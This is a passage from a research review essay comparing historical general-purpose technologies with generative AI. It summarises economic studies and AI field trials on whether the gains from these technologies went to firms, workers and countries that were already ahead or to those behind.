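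Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute that the gains had to be slow. They compared industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, in American urban counties near and far from early hydroelectric plants, between 1890 and 1940. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, the high-power industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. When the comparison ignored location, as in earlier research, the gains didn't appear until 1930. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of cheap electricity, which early power lines could not carry very far.

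Both accounts can be partly right, since a factory needed cheap electricity before it had any reason to reorganise. But they have different implications for who holds power. If reorganising takes everyone decades, the first users gain little from being first. If the main obstacle is access, those who get the technology early can gain straight away, and Fiszbein and colleagues' evidence suggests that factories near cheap hydropower did.

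### Large plants, small plants and newcomers

Steam engines favoured large plants. Using American censuses from 1850 to 1880, Atack, Bateman and Margo found in *Steam Power, Establishment Size, and Labor Productivity Growth* that large plants were much more likely to use steam and also gained more from it. Large plants therefore had an advantage in two of the four links, uptake and effect of use.

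Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaining Steam*, followed American flour and lumber mills over the same period. A steam engine was expensive even for a small mill, so small new mills often installed water power instead. Those that later grew had already paid for water works they couldn't easily sell. Switching to steam cost about two months' revenue in total, enough to keep many of them on water. Only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, so most of the mills still using water had opened after steam was available.

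Hornbeck and colleagues also simulated a new technology that was cheap to install but more expensive to run, and kept the cost of switching the same. In the simulation, it spread quickly because small mills chose it from the start. AI priced by the token has roughly this cost structure, as long as connecting it to a firm's systems is also cheap.

Existing mills lost value overall when steam arrived, because new mills were four times as likely to use it as established water-powered ones. Counties with poor rivers for water power, which had been at a disadvantage, adopted steam faster, and their milling output grew faster. Something similar happened with electricity. In 1929, cotton mills bought 77% of their power as electricity in North Carolina, where the industry was young, but only 41% in Massachusetts, where it was old.

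Damron found that larger cotton mills electrified sooner, even though electric motors can be almost any size and so might have helped small plants more than steam did. A mill's earlier productivity made no detectable difference to when it electrified. Among North Carolina's other factories in 1915, those owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals, but most of that difference disappears after accounting for industry and capital invested. Access to money seems to have mattered more to adoption than how well a plant was run.

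Electricity also reinforced differences between markets. Fiszbein and colleagues found that in markets where firms were already large, the number of firms fell and productivity rose with little growth in employment. In markets where firms were small, the number of firms rose and they hired more people. Fiszbein and colleagues suspect that large firms kept more of the gain by raising their markups over costs, but had no price data to check this.

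The evidence on workers is mixed. Damron found that electrification in cotton mills raised the pay of the best-paid men by about 4.5% and of the best-paid women by about 3%, but didn't raise the pay of the lowest-paid workers. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electrification reduced the share of skilled craftsmen and increased the share of low-skilled production workers. These findings don't strictly conflict, because one is about pay and the other is about the mix of jobs. But the second resembles what happened to the inventory clerks Autor and Thompson studied, who lost their expert tasks.

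### Computers and the largest firms

Firms that bought similar computers got different results. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen compared British workplaces owned by American multinationals with workplaces under other owners. The American-owned ones got more output from their information technology (IT). Those workplaces might have been better to begin with, so the economists also looked at takeovers. IT became more productive after an American multinational took over a workplace, but not after another foreign multinational did. A survey of managers across Europe suggested that the difference came mainly from how firms hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people. Good management made computers more productive, so computers widened the gap between well-run and badly run firms.

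Computers also widened the gap when a firm had software that its rivals could not buy. In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, Bessen (2020) studied software that American firms develop for their own use, such as a large retailer's logistics system. He estimated that this software explains most of the rise in industry concentration since about 1980, and that the four largest firms in each industry benefited disproportionately. It meets Chen and Meng's condition that the technology be proprietary. A firm might gain this kind of advantage from AI by combining a strong model with private data, but would not gain it by using the same chatbot as its rivals.

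Large American firms took a growing share of sales between 1982 and 2012. Using census data, Autor, Dorn and colleagues found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that the four largest firms' share of sales in the average industry rose from 38% to 43% in manufacturing and from 15% to 30% in retail. Labour's share of income fell most in the industries that concentrated most. It fell mainly because sales moved to "superstar" firms, which pay out less of their revenue in wages, while the typical firm's labour share changed little. Workers' bargaining position can therefore get worse even if their own employer changes nothing. Technology may have helped the largest firms grow, but so may globalisation and weaker competition policy.

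The trend is also much older than computers, and no general-purpose technology of the past century reversed it. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann used tax records to show that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% by the late 2010s. Before the 1970s, concentration rose mostly in manufacturing and mining, and afterwards mostly in services, retail and wholesale. It rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and IT. Those industries also increased their output more, so the largest firms probably grew partly by becoming more efficient. Customers benefit from that efficiency, but it still leaves the largest firms with more power over suppliers and smaller rivals.

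### Places and workers

Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, examined American counties from 1995 to 2000, when businesses were beginning to use the internet for more than email and browsing. This advanced use was associated with substantial wage growth in only the 6% of counties that already had large populations, high incomes, educated workers and many IT-intensive firms, despite early hopes that the internet would make location unimportant. It accounted for more than half of the difference in wage growth between these counties and the rest. The study covers only five years, and later uses of the internet may have spread more widely.

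Norway's government set out to bring broadband to the whole country, but limited funds meant that some areas got it years before others. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) used these delays as a natural experiment in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*. When broadband coverage in an area rose by 10 percentage points, skilled workers' wages rose by about 0.2%, while unskilled workers' prospects got slightly worse, so wider access increased the gap in pay. Broadband helped with analytical work and replaced some routine work.

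The best-known counterexample comes from Africa. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Hjort and Poulsen (2019) studied 12 countries as new undersea cables reached the coast. They compared places close to the main land cables with places further away, before and after the new connections. They found that employment rose by 3% to 13%, depending on the survey, and that people with little education benefited too. But when Roodman (2024) reanalysed the data with more accurate locations for the people surveyed and other reasonable changes, most of the results no longer held. Fast internet may still have spread gains in Africa, but this study is now weak evidence that it did.

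American farms are a clearer case of a gap that closed, in this case through government action. Damron notes that only about 10% of farms had electricity by 1930, when electricity already supplied about 80% of the power in manufacturing. Private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to scattered customers. From 1935, the federal Rural Electrification Administration made low-interest loans to farmers' cooperatives, which built the lines. By 1960, nearly every farm had electricity.

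Lewis and Severnini (2020), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, found that rural counties with early access to electricity kept growing faster for decades after the whole country had it. They also found that electricity increased farm employment and rural property values.

### Weapons

Technology also affects the balance of power between rulers and rebels. In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that expensive, complicated weapons such as tanks, battleships and bombers favour despotism, while cheap, simple ones such as muskets, rifles and hand grenades give ordinary people a chance. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", and thought that the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible. He feared that the atomic bomb would leave two or three huge states in control of the world.

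For *Jumping the Gun* (2023), Hariri and Wingender collected data on 29 military technologies that governments can use against their own people, covering all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. These weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. In Broadstreet's *The Perils of Modern Arms*, they report that autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median autocracy were half as likely to become democracies as less well-armed ones with similar incomes. Resistance movements made democratisation more likely only where weapons technology was not ahead of economic development.

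In *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, on The Journal of Politics blog, Hariri and Wingender suggest that rulers outside Western Europe entrenched themselves by importing modern arms before their societies had developed enough to demand reform. Rulers who fear an uprising may also buy more weapons, which would produce some of the same pattern, but Hariri and Wingender argue that the weapons themselves made a difference.

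These findings support Orwell's fear but not quite his explanation. Hariri and Wingender measured how advanced weapons were, not how expensive. Their list includes the breech-loading rifle, which Orwell thought still gave weak nations a chance. Wingender also told Scientia that weapons helped autocrats partly because they became cheaper, so rulers needed less tax revenue and fewer loyal men. Orwell assumed that everyone would get a cheap weapon, but a low price may mainly help the state if it can control who gets the weapon.

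### How AI differs

AI is spreading faster than any of these technologies did, which shortens the time late adopters go without it. But fast arrival does not reliably lead to equal use. In Comin and Mestieri's data, the internet took only six years to reach the average country and still left a wide gap in how intensively countries used it. Faster spread also gives governments less time to respond. American farms had decades to catch up with one fairly stable technology, whereas frontier AI models keep improving. A country could receive each new model within months and still always be one model behind. That lag might hardly matter for its bookkeeping, but it could matter a great deal for its cyber defences.

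AI also reaches most users over networks that already exist. A small firm doesn't need to be near a dam or buy an engine, and can start with one employee and a subscription. This favours weaker actors, as in Hornbeck and colleagues' simulation. It could also favour new firms over established ones with old software and settled routines. But only people with a reliable connection benefit. And if David and Wright are right about electric motors, adding a chatbot to an office without reorganising the work may help about as little as using a motor to turn the old shafts.

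The supply of frontier AI is much more concentrated than the supply of steam engines was. In the period Hornbeck and colleagues study, most American factories bought steam equipment from local makers, and a mill that owned an engine could keep running it whatever the maker wanted. Someone who uses an AI model over the internet depends every day on its developer, which can raise the price, restrict what the model does, withdraw it, or use a stronger version itself. Electric utilities had some of this power, but each served a limited area, American states regulated their rates, and a utility could not use its own electricity to compete in every customer's business.

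Competition between developers limits this power. An open-weight model also gives its user something like the mill owner's independence, if the user can afford the computers to run it. Users who need the best model have fewer alternatives. American farmers ignored by private utilities could borrow enough to build their own power lines, but few groups of users could borrow enough to train a frontier model.

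## Trials that give everyone the same tool and task

Data on steam, electricity and computers mix together who got a technology, who used it and what it did for them. Trials of AI can isolate the effect of use. Researchers or an employer give an AI tool to some people and not to others, set both groups the same kind of work and compare the results. If the tool is assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Most people also try a tool that is already on their screen, so uptake varies less than in ordinary life.

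### Weaker workers usually gain more

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The company could train only a few agents at a time, so some got the assistant months before others, and the economists compared the two groups. Managers chose who went first, which could have skewed the comparison, but a small pilot that assigned the assistant at random gave similar results.

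Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled agents gained far more, while the most skilled solved no more per hour than before and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

Other trials found a similar pattern in different kinds of work. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let half use ChatGPT for the second. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and scored 18% higher. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half planned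 a new shoe, from first ideas to press release, and those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and scored about 30% higher.

In three trials, Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer gave some of their software developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they write. Walsh reports in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that Cui and colleagues found developers with access completed 26% more tasks a week. Cui's team couldn't see the code itself, so they don't know whether its quality changed.

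In early 2024, Alibaba tested an AI assistant with 5,940 support agents who had less than a year's experience. At the start of each chat, the assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that customers' ratings rose slightly on average, but 38% of customers still came back with the same problem within three days. The assistant did not give agents any more authority to offer refunds.

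The table shows how the gains differed by skill. The consultants' figures and the number of developers come from a review of these studies by Cruces and colleagues.

| Trial | People | AI | Effect on weaker users | Effect on stronger users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | GPT-based assistant, 2020–21 | 36% more problems solved per hour (bottom fifth) | No change (top fifth) |
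| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | GPT-3.5, early 2023 | 1–2 points higher on a 7-point scale, and about 10 minutes faster | Same marks, about 10 minutes faster |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4, spring 2023 | Marks up 43% (bottom half) | Marks up 17% (top half) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | GitHub Copilot | 27–39% more tasks (new and junior staff) | 8–13% more tasks (senior staff) |
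| Ni and colleagues | 5,940 support agents | Assistant using Alibaba's Qwen models, early 2024 | Ratings up 0.81 points out of 5 (bottom fifth) | Ratings down 0.28 points (top fifth) |

Some of this narrowing may have happened without AI. If researchers sort people by one earlier test, the bottom group will include some who had a bad day and will tend to do better next time anyway. The consultants' figures may partly reflect this, because they compare AI users with their own earlier scores. Noy and Zhang's result is less vulnerable to this problem because they also tracked people who didn't have ChatGPT. The correlation between marks on the first and second tasks was 0.41 in that group, but only 0.14 among people with ChatGPT.

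The Alibaba figures look too extreme for a tool that drafts an opening message. The best agents used the assistant in only 18% of their chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would cut their ratings by about 1.5 points out of 5. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routine, so that they spent longer in other chats and kept customers waiting. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. If the direction is right, the gap narrowed partly because the best agents got worse.

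When employers supplied the tools, weaker workers also tended to use them more than stronger workers did. At Alibaba, the bottom fifth of workers used the assistant in 39% of their chats, about twice as often as the top fifth. Newer and more junior developers also adopted Copilot at higher rates, although average uptake at the three companies was only about 60% after a year. So a general reluctance among weaker workers can't fully explain why AI use elsewhere is concentrated among people who are already ahead.

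### An experiment on education gaps

Most of these trials compare people in the same job at the same company, who differ much less than the general population because their employer has already selected them. Cruces and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies in late 2025. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further course of study, while the more educated group had completed more than half of one.

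Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to read a short report, work out the cause and propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 84% of those did. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same case without AI.

The table shows scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Zero is the average for less educated people without AI.

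| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the cause with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
| Later questions, never had AI | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Later questions, AI taken away | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

AI clearly narrowed the gap in task scores, but "three-quarters" is a rough figure. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 0.17 to 0.65 standard deviations, so AI could have closed anywhere from a third of the gap to all of it. This result doesn't have the bad-day problem, because education doesn't change from one test to the next.

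Much of the gap came back when people no longer had the AI. The later questions were a different test, so the right comparison for the 0.200 gap is the 0.300 gap on the same questions among people who never had AI. A reduction of a third would be worthwhile, but it could easily be due to chance. Less educated people who had used AI did somewhat better on these questions than those who hadn't, so relying on the assistant didn't leave them worse off. But the questions came straight after the task and were about the same case, so they show what people remembered and are weak evidence of whether they could solve a new problem alone.

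Among participants who asked the AI for help with most of the task, Cruces and colleagues found that those who spent longer on it retained more. The quick and slow groups did about equally well on the task itself (1.97 and 1.88), but on the later questions the slow group scored 0.73 and the quick group only 0.07. Participants chose how long to spend, so the slow ones may have been more conscientious. Still, the result suggests that an employer who looks only at the finished work can't tell who understood it.

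The chat logs help explain why a small gap remained with AI. People in both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task. But more educated people gave the AI more detailed guidance on how to reason about the problem, while less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in its entire answer. The experiment probably understates how much such skills matter at work, because the assistant already had the report. In most jobs, users have to work out what information the AI needs and find it themselves.

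### Why the weakest gain most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI assistant they studied passed on the habits of the best agents. Its developer trained it on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers. Novices therefore got suggestions based on what an expert would say, which gave experts little that was new. Brynjolfsson told Stanford HAI, in *Will Generative AI Make You More Productive at Work?* (2023), that the suggestions "capture the knowledge embodied in their own behaviors".

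Several findings fit this explanation:

- **Wording.** Less skilled agents changed how they wrote more than skilled agents did, and the two groups' messages became more alike.
- **Outages.** When the software failed, agents who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This was true mainly of those who had followed its suggestions closely, so they seem to have learned something.
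- **Unfamiliar problems.** The assistant saved about 15% of the time on the kinds of problem an agent had met least often, and 10% on the most familiar ones.

If this explanation is right, the employer also now has its best agents' know-how in a tool that any new recruit can use, which makes those agents easier to replace. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay such workers for the data they provide.

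This can't explain the result of the writing trial, because nobody had trained ChatGPT on the best participants' work. In that trial, the AI mostly did the task itself. A third of ChatGPT users said they submitted its first answer unchanged, and most of the others made only light edits. Noy and Zhang also had graders mark ChatGPT's own answers, and the people using it scored no higher on average than ChatGPT alone. The tool worked almost entirely by setting a minimum standard, and weak writers gained most because they started furthest below it.

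Gaps in scores may also narrow because the marking scale has a maximum. Someone who already scores 6 out of 7 can improve by only one point, however good the tool is. This may partly explain why the best writers' gains in the writing trial appeared only as saved time. It probably isn't the main reason for the Argentine result, because only 13% of less educated and 21% of more educated participants scored 9.75 or more out of 10 with AI. But a larger share of the more educated group scored near the top, so the scale may have hidden some of their gains and made the gap look slightly narrower than it was.

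A more serious objection is that researchers chose tasks that suited AI. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks called for clear, generic writing and needed no inside knowledge or precise facts. The Argentine task was self-contained, and the researchers designed it to be hard for less educated people without AI. That made sense because they needed a gap to test whether AI could close it. But the three-quarters result comes from one kind of task and can't be applied to office work in general.

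Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the other half of their consultants a task that didn't suit AI. They had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain the answer, but notes from staff interviews showed that the obvious choice was wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 plus training in how to use it, 60% did. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more persuasive, even when those recommendations were wrong.

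The researchers had adjusted this task until GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The result shows that good consultants may not notice when they have such a task, but not how often such tasks come up at work. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) reviewed the experiments and concluded that the gains depend partly on users' expertise and their ability to judge the output. The skill multiplier should apply here, with experts pulling ahead because they catch the mistakes.

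A few studies find that people who were already better at the task gain more. Cruces and colleagues cite two. In Roldan (2024), which studied a university debating competition, the better debaters benefited most. In the other, a trial in Kenya, AI advice helped strong entrepreneurs and hurt weak ones. In both cases, people had to decide how to use the AI's suggestions and could not just hand in its answer. A debate is also a direct contest, so it is closer to power over others than a writing test is. One competition is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that AI narrows gaps in contests because it does so in written work.

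### Better models and AI agents

The best-known trials used models from 2020 to 2023. The support agents' assistant predates ChatGPT by about two years, and even GPT-4.1 is well behind the frontier models of late 2026. These results are good evidence about the tools tested, but weaker evidence about current frontier AI.

Better AI could change the pattern in either direction. A current AI model might well solve the consultants' brand problem, which would turn it from a multiplier task into a floor task, but companies could then give their consultants harder problems. Cruces and colleagues say their result could weaken or reverse as AI improves. They cite a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which inequality can rise at some stages of AI progress and fall at others.

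All of these trials also tested assistants, not AI agents that could take over a whole job. The writing trial comes closest to testing agents, because so many people let ChatGPT do everything. It suggests that two people who give the same agent the same job will get much the same result, whatever their skill. But their employer would then have little reason to pay either of them to do it.

Skill could still matter in deciding which jobs to give the agents, checking their work and running many at once. An expert who can supervise twenty agents would then get far more done than a novice who can supervise two. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts this for autonomous AI. A good test would give novices and experts the same agents and the same budget, let them run as many as they could manage, and count only correct work. If the novices still gained most, the pattern from the assistant trials would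 hold for agents too.

### What equal access leaves out

Trials give people the tool, so they can't show who would have sought it out. Two months after their experiment, Noy and Zhang found that 42% of the participants who had been offered ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. Trying it once made a lasting difference, but most people who had tried it still weren't using it every week, even though it had cut their working time by 40%. In an earlier follow-up, about a third of non-users said that their employer didn't allow ChatGPT or that it was usually unavailable during the day.

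If only the more educated people in the Argentine trial had AI, they would score 1.382 and the less educated would score 0, a gap two and a half times as wide as before AI. The gap would narrow only if less educated people took up AI more than two-thirds as often as more educated people, because their gain is about one and a half times as large (1.242 against 0.834). If 60% of the more educated and 30% of the less educated used AI, the gap would grow from 0.55 to about 0.68. People who choose to use AI may gain more or less than the trial's participants did.

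The trials also provide little evidence about who keeps the gain. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical support agent's pay, so agents who solved more problems may have earned more, at least until the company raised its targets. But the economists had no data on individual pay, or on whether the company hired more people or fewer. They point out that it could respond by hiring more novices, who are now more productive, or by developing AI that replaces them altogether. The 36% gain is consistent with either response, but hiring more novices would help less skilled workers and replacing them would hurt them.

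A trial inside one company also doesn't measure any gap that opens between that company and its competitors. The workplace trials took place at some of the world's largest companies, which could afford to build or buy a tool and train thousands of people to use it.

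## Studies in which people choose whether and how to use AI

In ordinary life, people decide whether to use an AI tool, what to ask it and which of its answers to act on. Any of these decisions could favour people who are already ahead. Some experiments let participants make some of these decisions, and surveys and usage records show who uses AI on their own initiative.

### Business advice in Kenya

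*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 Kenyans who ran small businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food outlets and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. In 2023, the researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners free use of a business assistant on WhatsApp. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got a standard business guide, which only one owner later mentioned. Everyone reported their revenue and profit three times before the experiment began and four times in the two months afterwards.

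On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But Otis and colleagues had planned from the start to compare owners whose businesses were doing well with those whose businesses were not. The weaker half did about 8% worse with the assistant than without it, and the stronger half did just over 15% better. If a weak business earns 100 and a strong one 200, those changes take them to 92 and 230, so the strong business goes from earning 2 times as much as the weak one to 2.5 times as much.

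The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, whose results varied so much that the true effect could be zero. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and concludes only that stronger businesses "may have benefited". The bad-day problem doesn't arise here, because the researchers compared each half with similar owners who had no assistant.

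In their later analysis, Otis and colleagues found that weaker and stronger owners were about equally likely to use the assistant (88% and 84%), sent a similar number of messages and asked about similar subjects. A computer model trained to tell the two groups apart by their questions was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The advice the two groups received was just as hard to tell apart. These findings contradict an early draft, which reported that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems.

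The groups differed in which advice they followed. Owners received about two dozen suggestions each, on average. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. Stronger owners made changes that suited their own business. One started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts. These findings are exploratory and less certain than the main result.

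Advice that sounds sensible, such as cutting prices, can do harm. In an invented example, a stall buys snacks for 8 shillings each and sells 100 a day at 10 shillings, for a daily profit of 200 shillings. If the owner cuts the price to 9, the stall has to sell 200 a day to earn the same profit.

In the Argentine trial, the assistant already had the relevant facts and people could paste in its answer. The Kenyan assistant had only the information an owner typed, and the owner had to choose among its suggestions and carry them out, which makes this a multiplier task. A better model might prompt owners for more information first and give fewer bad suggestions, so the harm may not carry over to current AI. David Holtz, who worked on the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that the assistant cost only a few dollars per participant and that human coaches might help owners use its advice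 well.

### Skill with AI and knowledge of the work

Otis and colleagues found that owners who already used ChatGPT every week gained no more from the assistant than other owners did. Practice with AI therefore seems to have added little to the stronger owners' advantage, which probably came from knowing their business.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They gave 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, three days to learn how large language models work. Some students could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the others 48%. Students with better grades or more knowledge of the subject didn't gain noticeably more from ChatGPT. Students gained more if they were skilled at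 using AI, meaning they could write precise prompts, check the answers and refine their requests. Beginners gained a lot if they had this skill and much less if they lacked it.

If that is right, AI could change who is ahead instead of widening the old gaps, unless the people who become skilled with AI are mainly those already ahead. But the evidence is shaky. Anand and Idan describe their measure of the skill inconsistently, first as students' ratings of themselves and later as something the researchers inferred from students' performance. The exam was also about language models, so students who were good at using them may have found the subject easier, although Anand and Idan adjusted for scores on an earlier test. And 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 from the group with it.

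Anand and Idan also gave some of the beginners with ChatGPT a list of topics in a suggested order. These students averaged 45%, against 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and their scores were less spread out. The difference could be due to chance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment at IG Group, a trading company, in which knowledge of the work mattered. Researchers from Harvard and Stanford asked 78 employees to plan and write investing articles with AI. Twelve were web analysts, who wrote such articles for a living, 26 worked in marketing, and 40 were technical staff such as software developers. All three groups planned the articles about equally well, but for the writing, the analysts averaged 3.96 out of 5, the marketers 3.92, and the technical staff 3.42.

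All these marks are for work done with AI, so they show how much of the gap remained but not how much AI had closed. The comparison group of twelve analysts is also very small. Still, the result suggests that AI helps people most with work close to what they already know. AI may therefore weaken the position of specialists, such as IG's web analysts, whose work people in related jobs can now do, while leaving people from more distant fields some way behind.

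### Whether practice makes users better

If people get better at using AI by using it, early users could build a lead that keeps growing. In a March 2026 report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude. These users also brought Claude more work and harder tasks, so Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow kind of task, which reduced the difference to about 3 points. When it also adjusted for country, model and type of use, the difference was about 4 points.

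These adjustments make it unlikely that longer-standing users succeed only because they choose different tasks. They don't show that users learned, because the longer-standing users may have been more successful from the start. Suppose half of all new users succeed 70% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 65%. If everyone in the second half quits within six months, the average rises to 70% even if no one has learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and notes that early adopters may be more technical. To tell whether users learn, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first day and count those who quit.

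Practice with AI can also get in the way of learning the work itself. In an experiment Imas describes, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave AI help to developers who were learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who handed most of the work to the AI scored below 40% on a test afterwards. Those who asked for explanations or checked its output did about as well as people who had learned without AI. The experiment had only 52 participants, and those with AI chose how to use it. But its results are consistent with the Argentine trial, where people who spent longer with the AI remembered more.

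### Expertise and AI agents

Most of this research concerns chatbots that give advice or drafts, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers agents. It draws on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 in which people used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. A "verified success" required hard evidence, such as the software passing a test.

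| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Claude also did more work per instruction for experts, typically taking 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices. That fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction that autonomous AI helps the most knowledgeable people. But intermediate users did almost as well as experts, so a working knowledge of the subject seems enough to get most of the benefit.

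The relevant knowledge was often about something other than programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows exactly what a program must check can now get it built without being able to write it, so programmers lose some of the advantage of having a rare skill.

The gap between novices and experts is easy to overinterpret. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than the reverse, so a user may look more expert because the session went well. The figures also don't show how much the agent added, because they measure only success with it, and nobody knows how often each group would succeed alone. If novices would succeed 2% of the time alone and experts 25%, reaching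 15% and 33% with it would be a gain of 13 points for novices and 8 for experts.

### Who uses AI at work

In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to official records of their earnings and careers. The survey took place about a year after ChatGPT's launch and covered 11 occupations in which it could save time. 41% of the workers had used it for their job.

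Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have done so than men in the same occupation. The gap was still 12 points between colleagues with similar tasks at the same workplace. Attitudes toward AI may be one reason. In a study of Norwegian business students that Imas cites, women were more likely to regard using AI as cheating and to give up if it didn't help at first, and the gender gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for such attitudes.

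Danish users had also earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates imply that, among people of the same age, experience, wealth and gender, someone who earned twice as much was only about 6 percentage points more likely to use it. Years of schooling and school grades made no difference.

But younger and less experienced workers used ChatGPT more. A worker ten years younger than another was about 7 percentage points more likely to have used it for work. So in these occupations, the people who gain most in trials also started using the tool sooner.

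Knowing that AI saves time doesn't seem to be enough to make people use it. Humlum and Vestergaard told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks, but those workers didn't use it any more than the others did. The main obstacles workers reported were employer restrictions and a need for training.

In their later survey, from the end of 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard found that where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers offered all three, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily. Part of the difference may arise because employers with enthusiastic staff are more likely to invest in AI.

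The same data contain a small sign of upward mobility. Chatbot users were more likely than similar non-users to have changed occupation, most often to IT support or office work, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Too few users switched to affect the average, and people keen to change jobs may also be keen to try new tools. But one would expect this kind of movement if AI gave people access to expertise they lacked.

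Imas reports that Chen and Stratton (2026) studied about 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms and found that only about half had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their firm bought them. Coding activity rose by 8.5%. Senior engineers seemed to benefit slightly more than junior ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The kind of firm mattered more than seniority. Output rose at firms that sell software, but not at firms such as retailers and banks that only use software to support another business.

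### Whether choice explains the puzzle

Imas and Shukla think trials show what AI could do if everyone used it well. Outside trials, people have to find the tools, tasks and training themselves, which is easier for those with more skill, better jobs and more supportive employers. They therefore expect training and encouragement from managers to spread the gains more widely.

The evidence on who uses AI supports only part of this account. As the account predicts, women and lower-paid workers in Denmark used ChatGPT less. But experienced workers there also used it less, and Alibaba's best support agents used their AI assistant less than the weakest did. The clearest signs of concentration come from comparing different kinds of job, or rich and poor countries. For example, a Boston Consulting Group survey found that managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers.

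This suggests a simpler explanation for some of the puzzle. The two kinds of research often compare different people. Most trials compare a novice with an expert in the same job, while studies of usage data often compare a manager with a shop assistant, or the United States with a poor country. Both sets of findings could therefore be correct.

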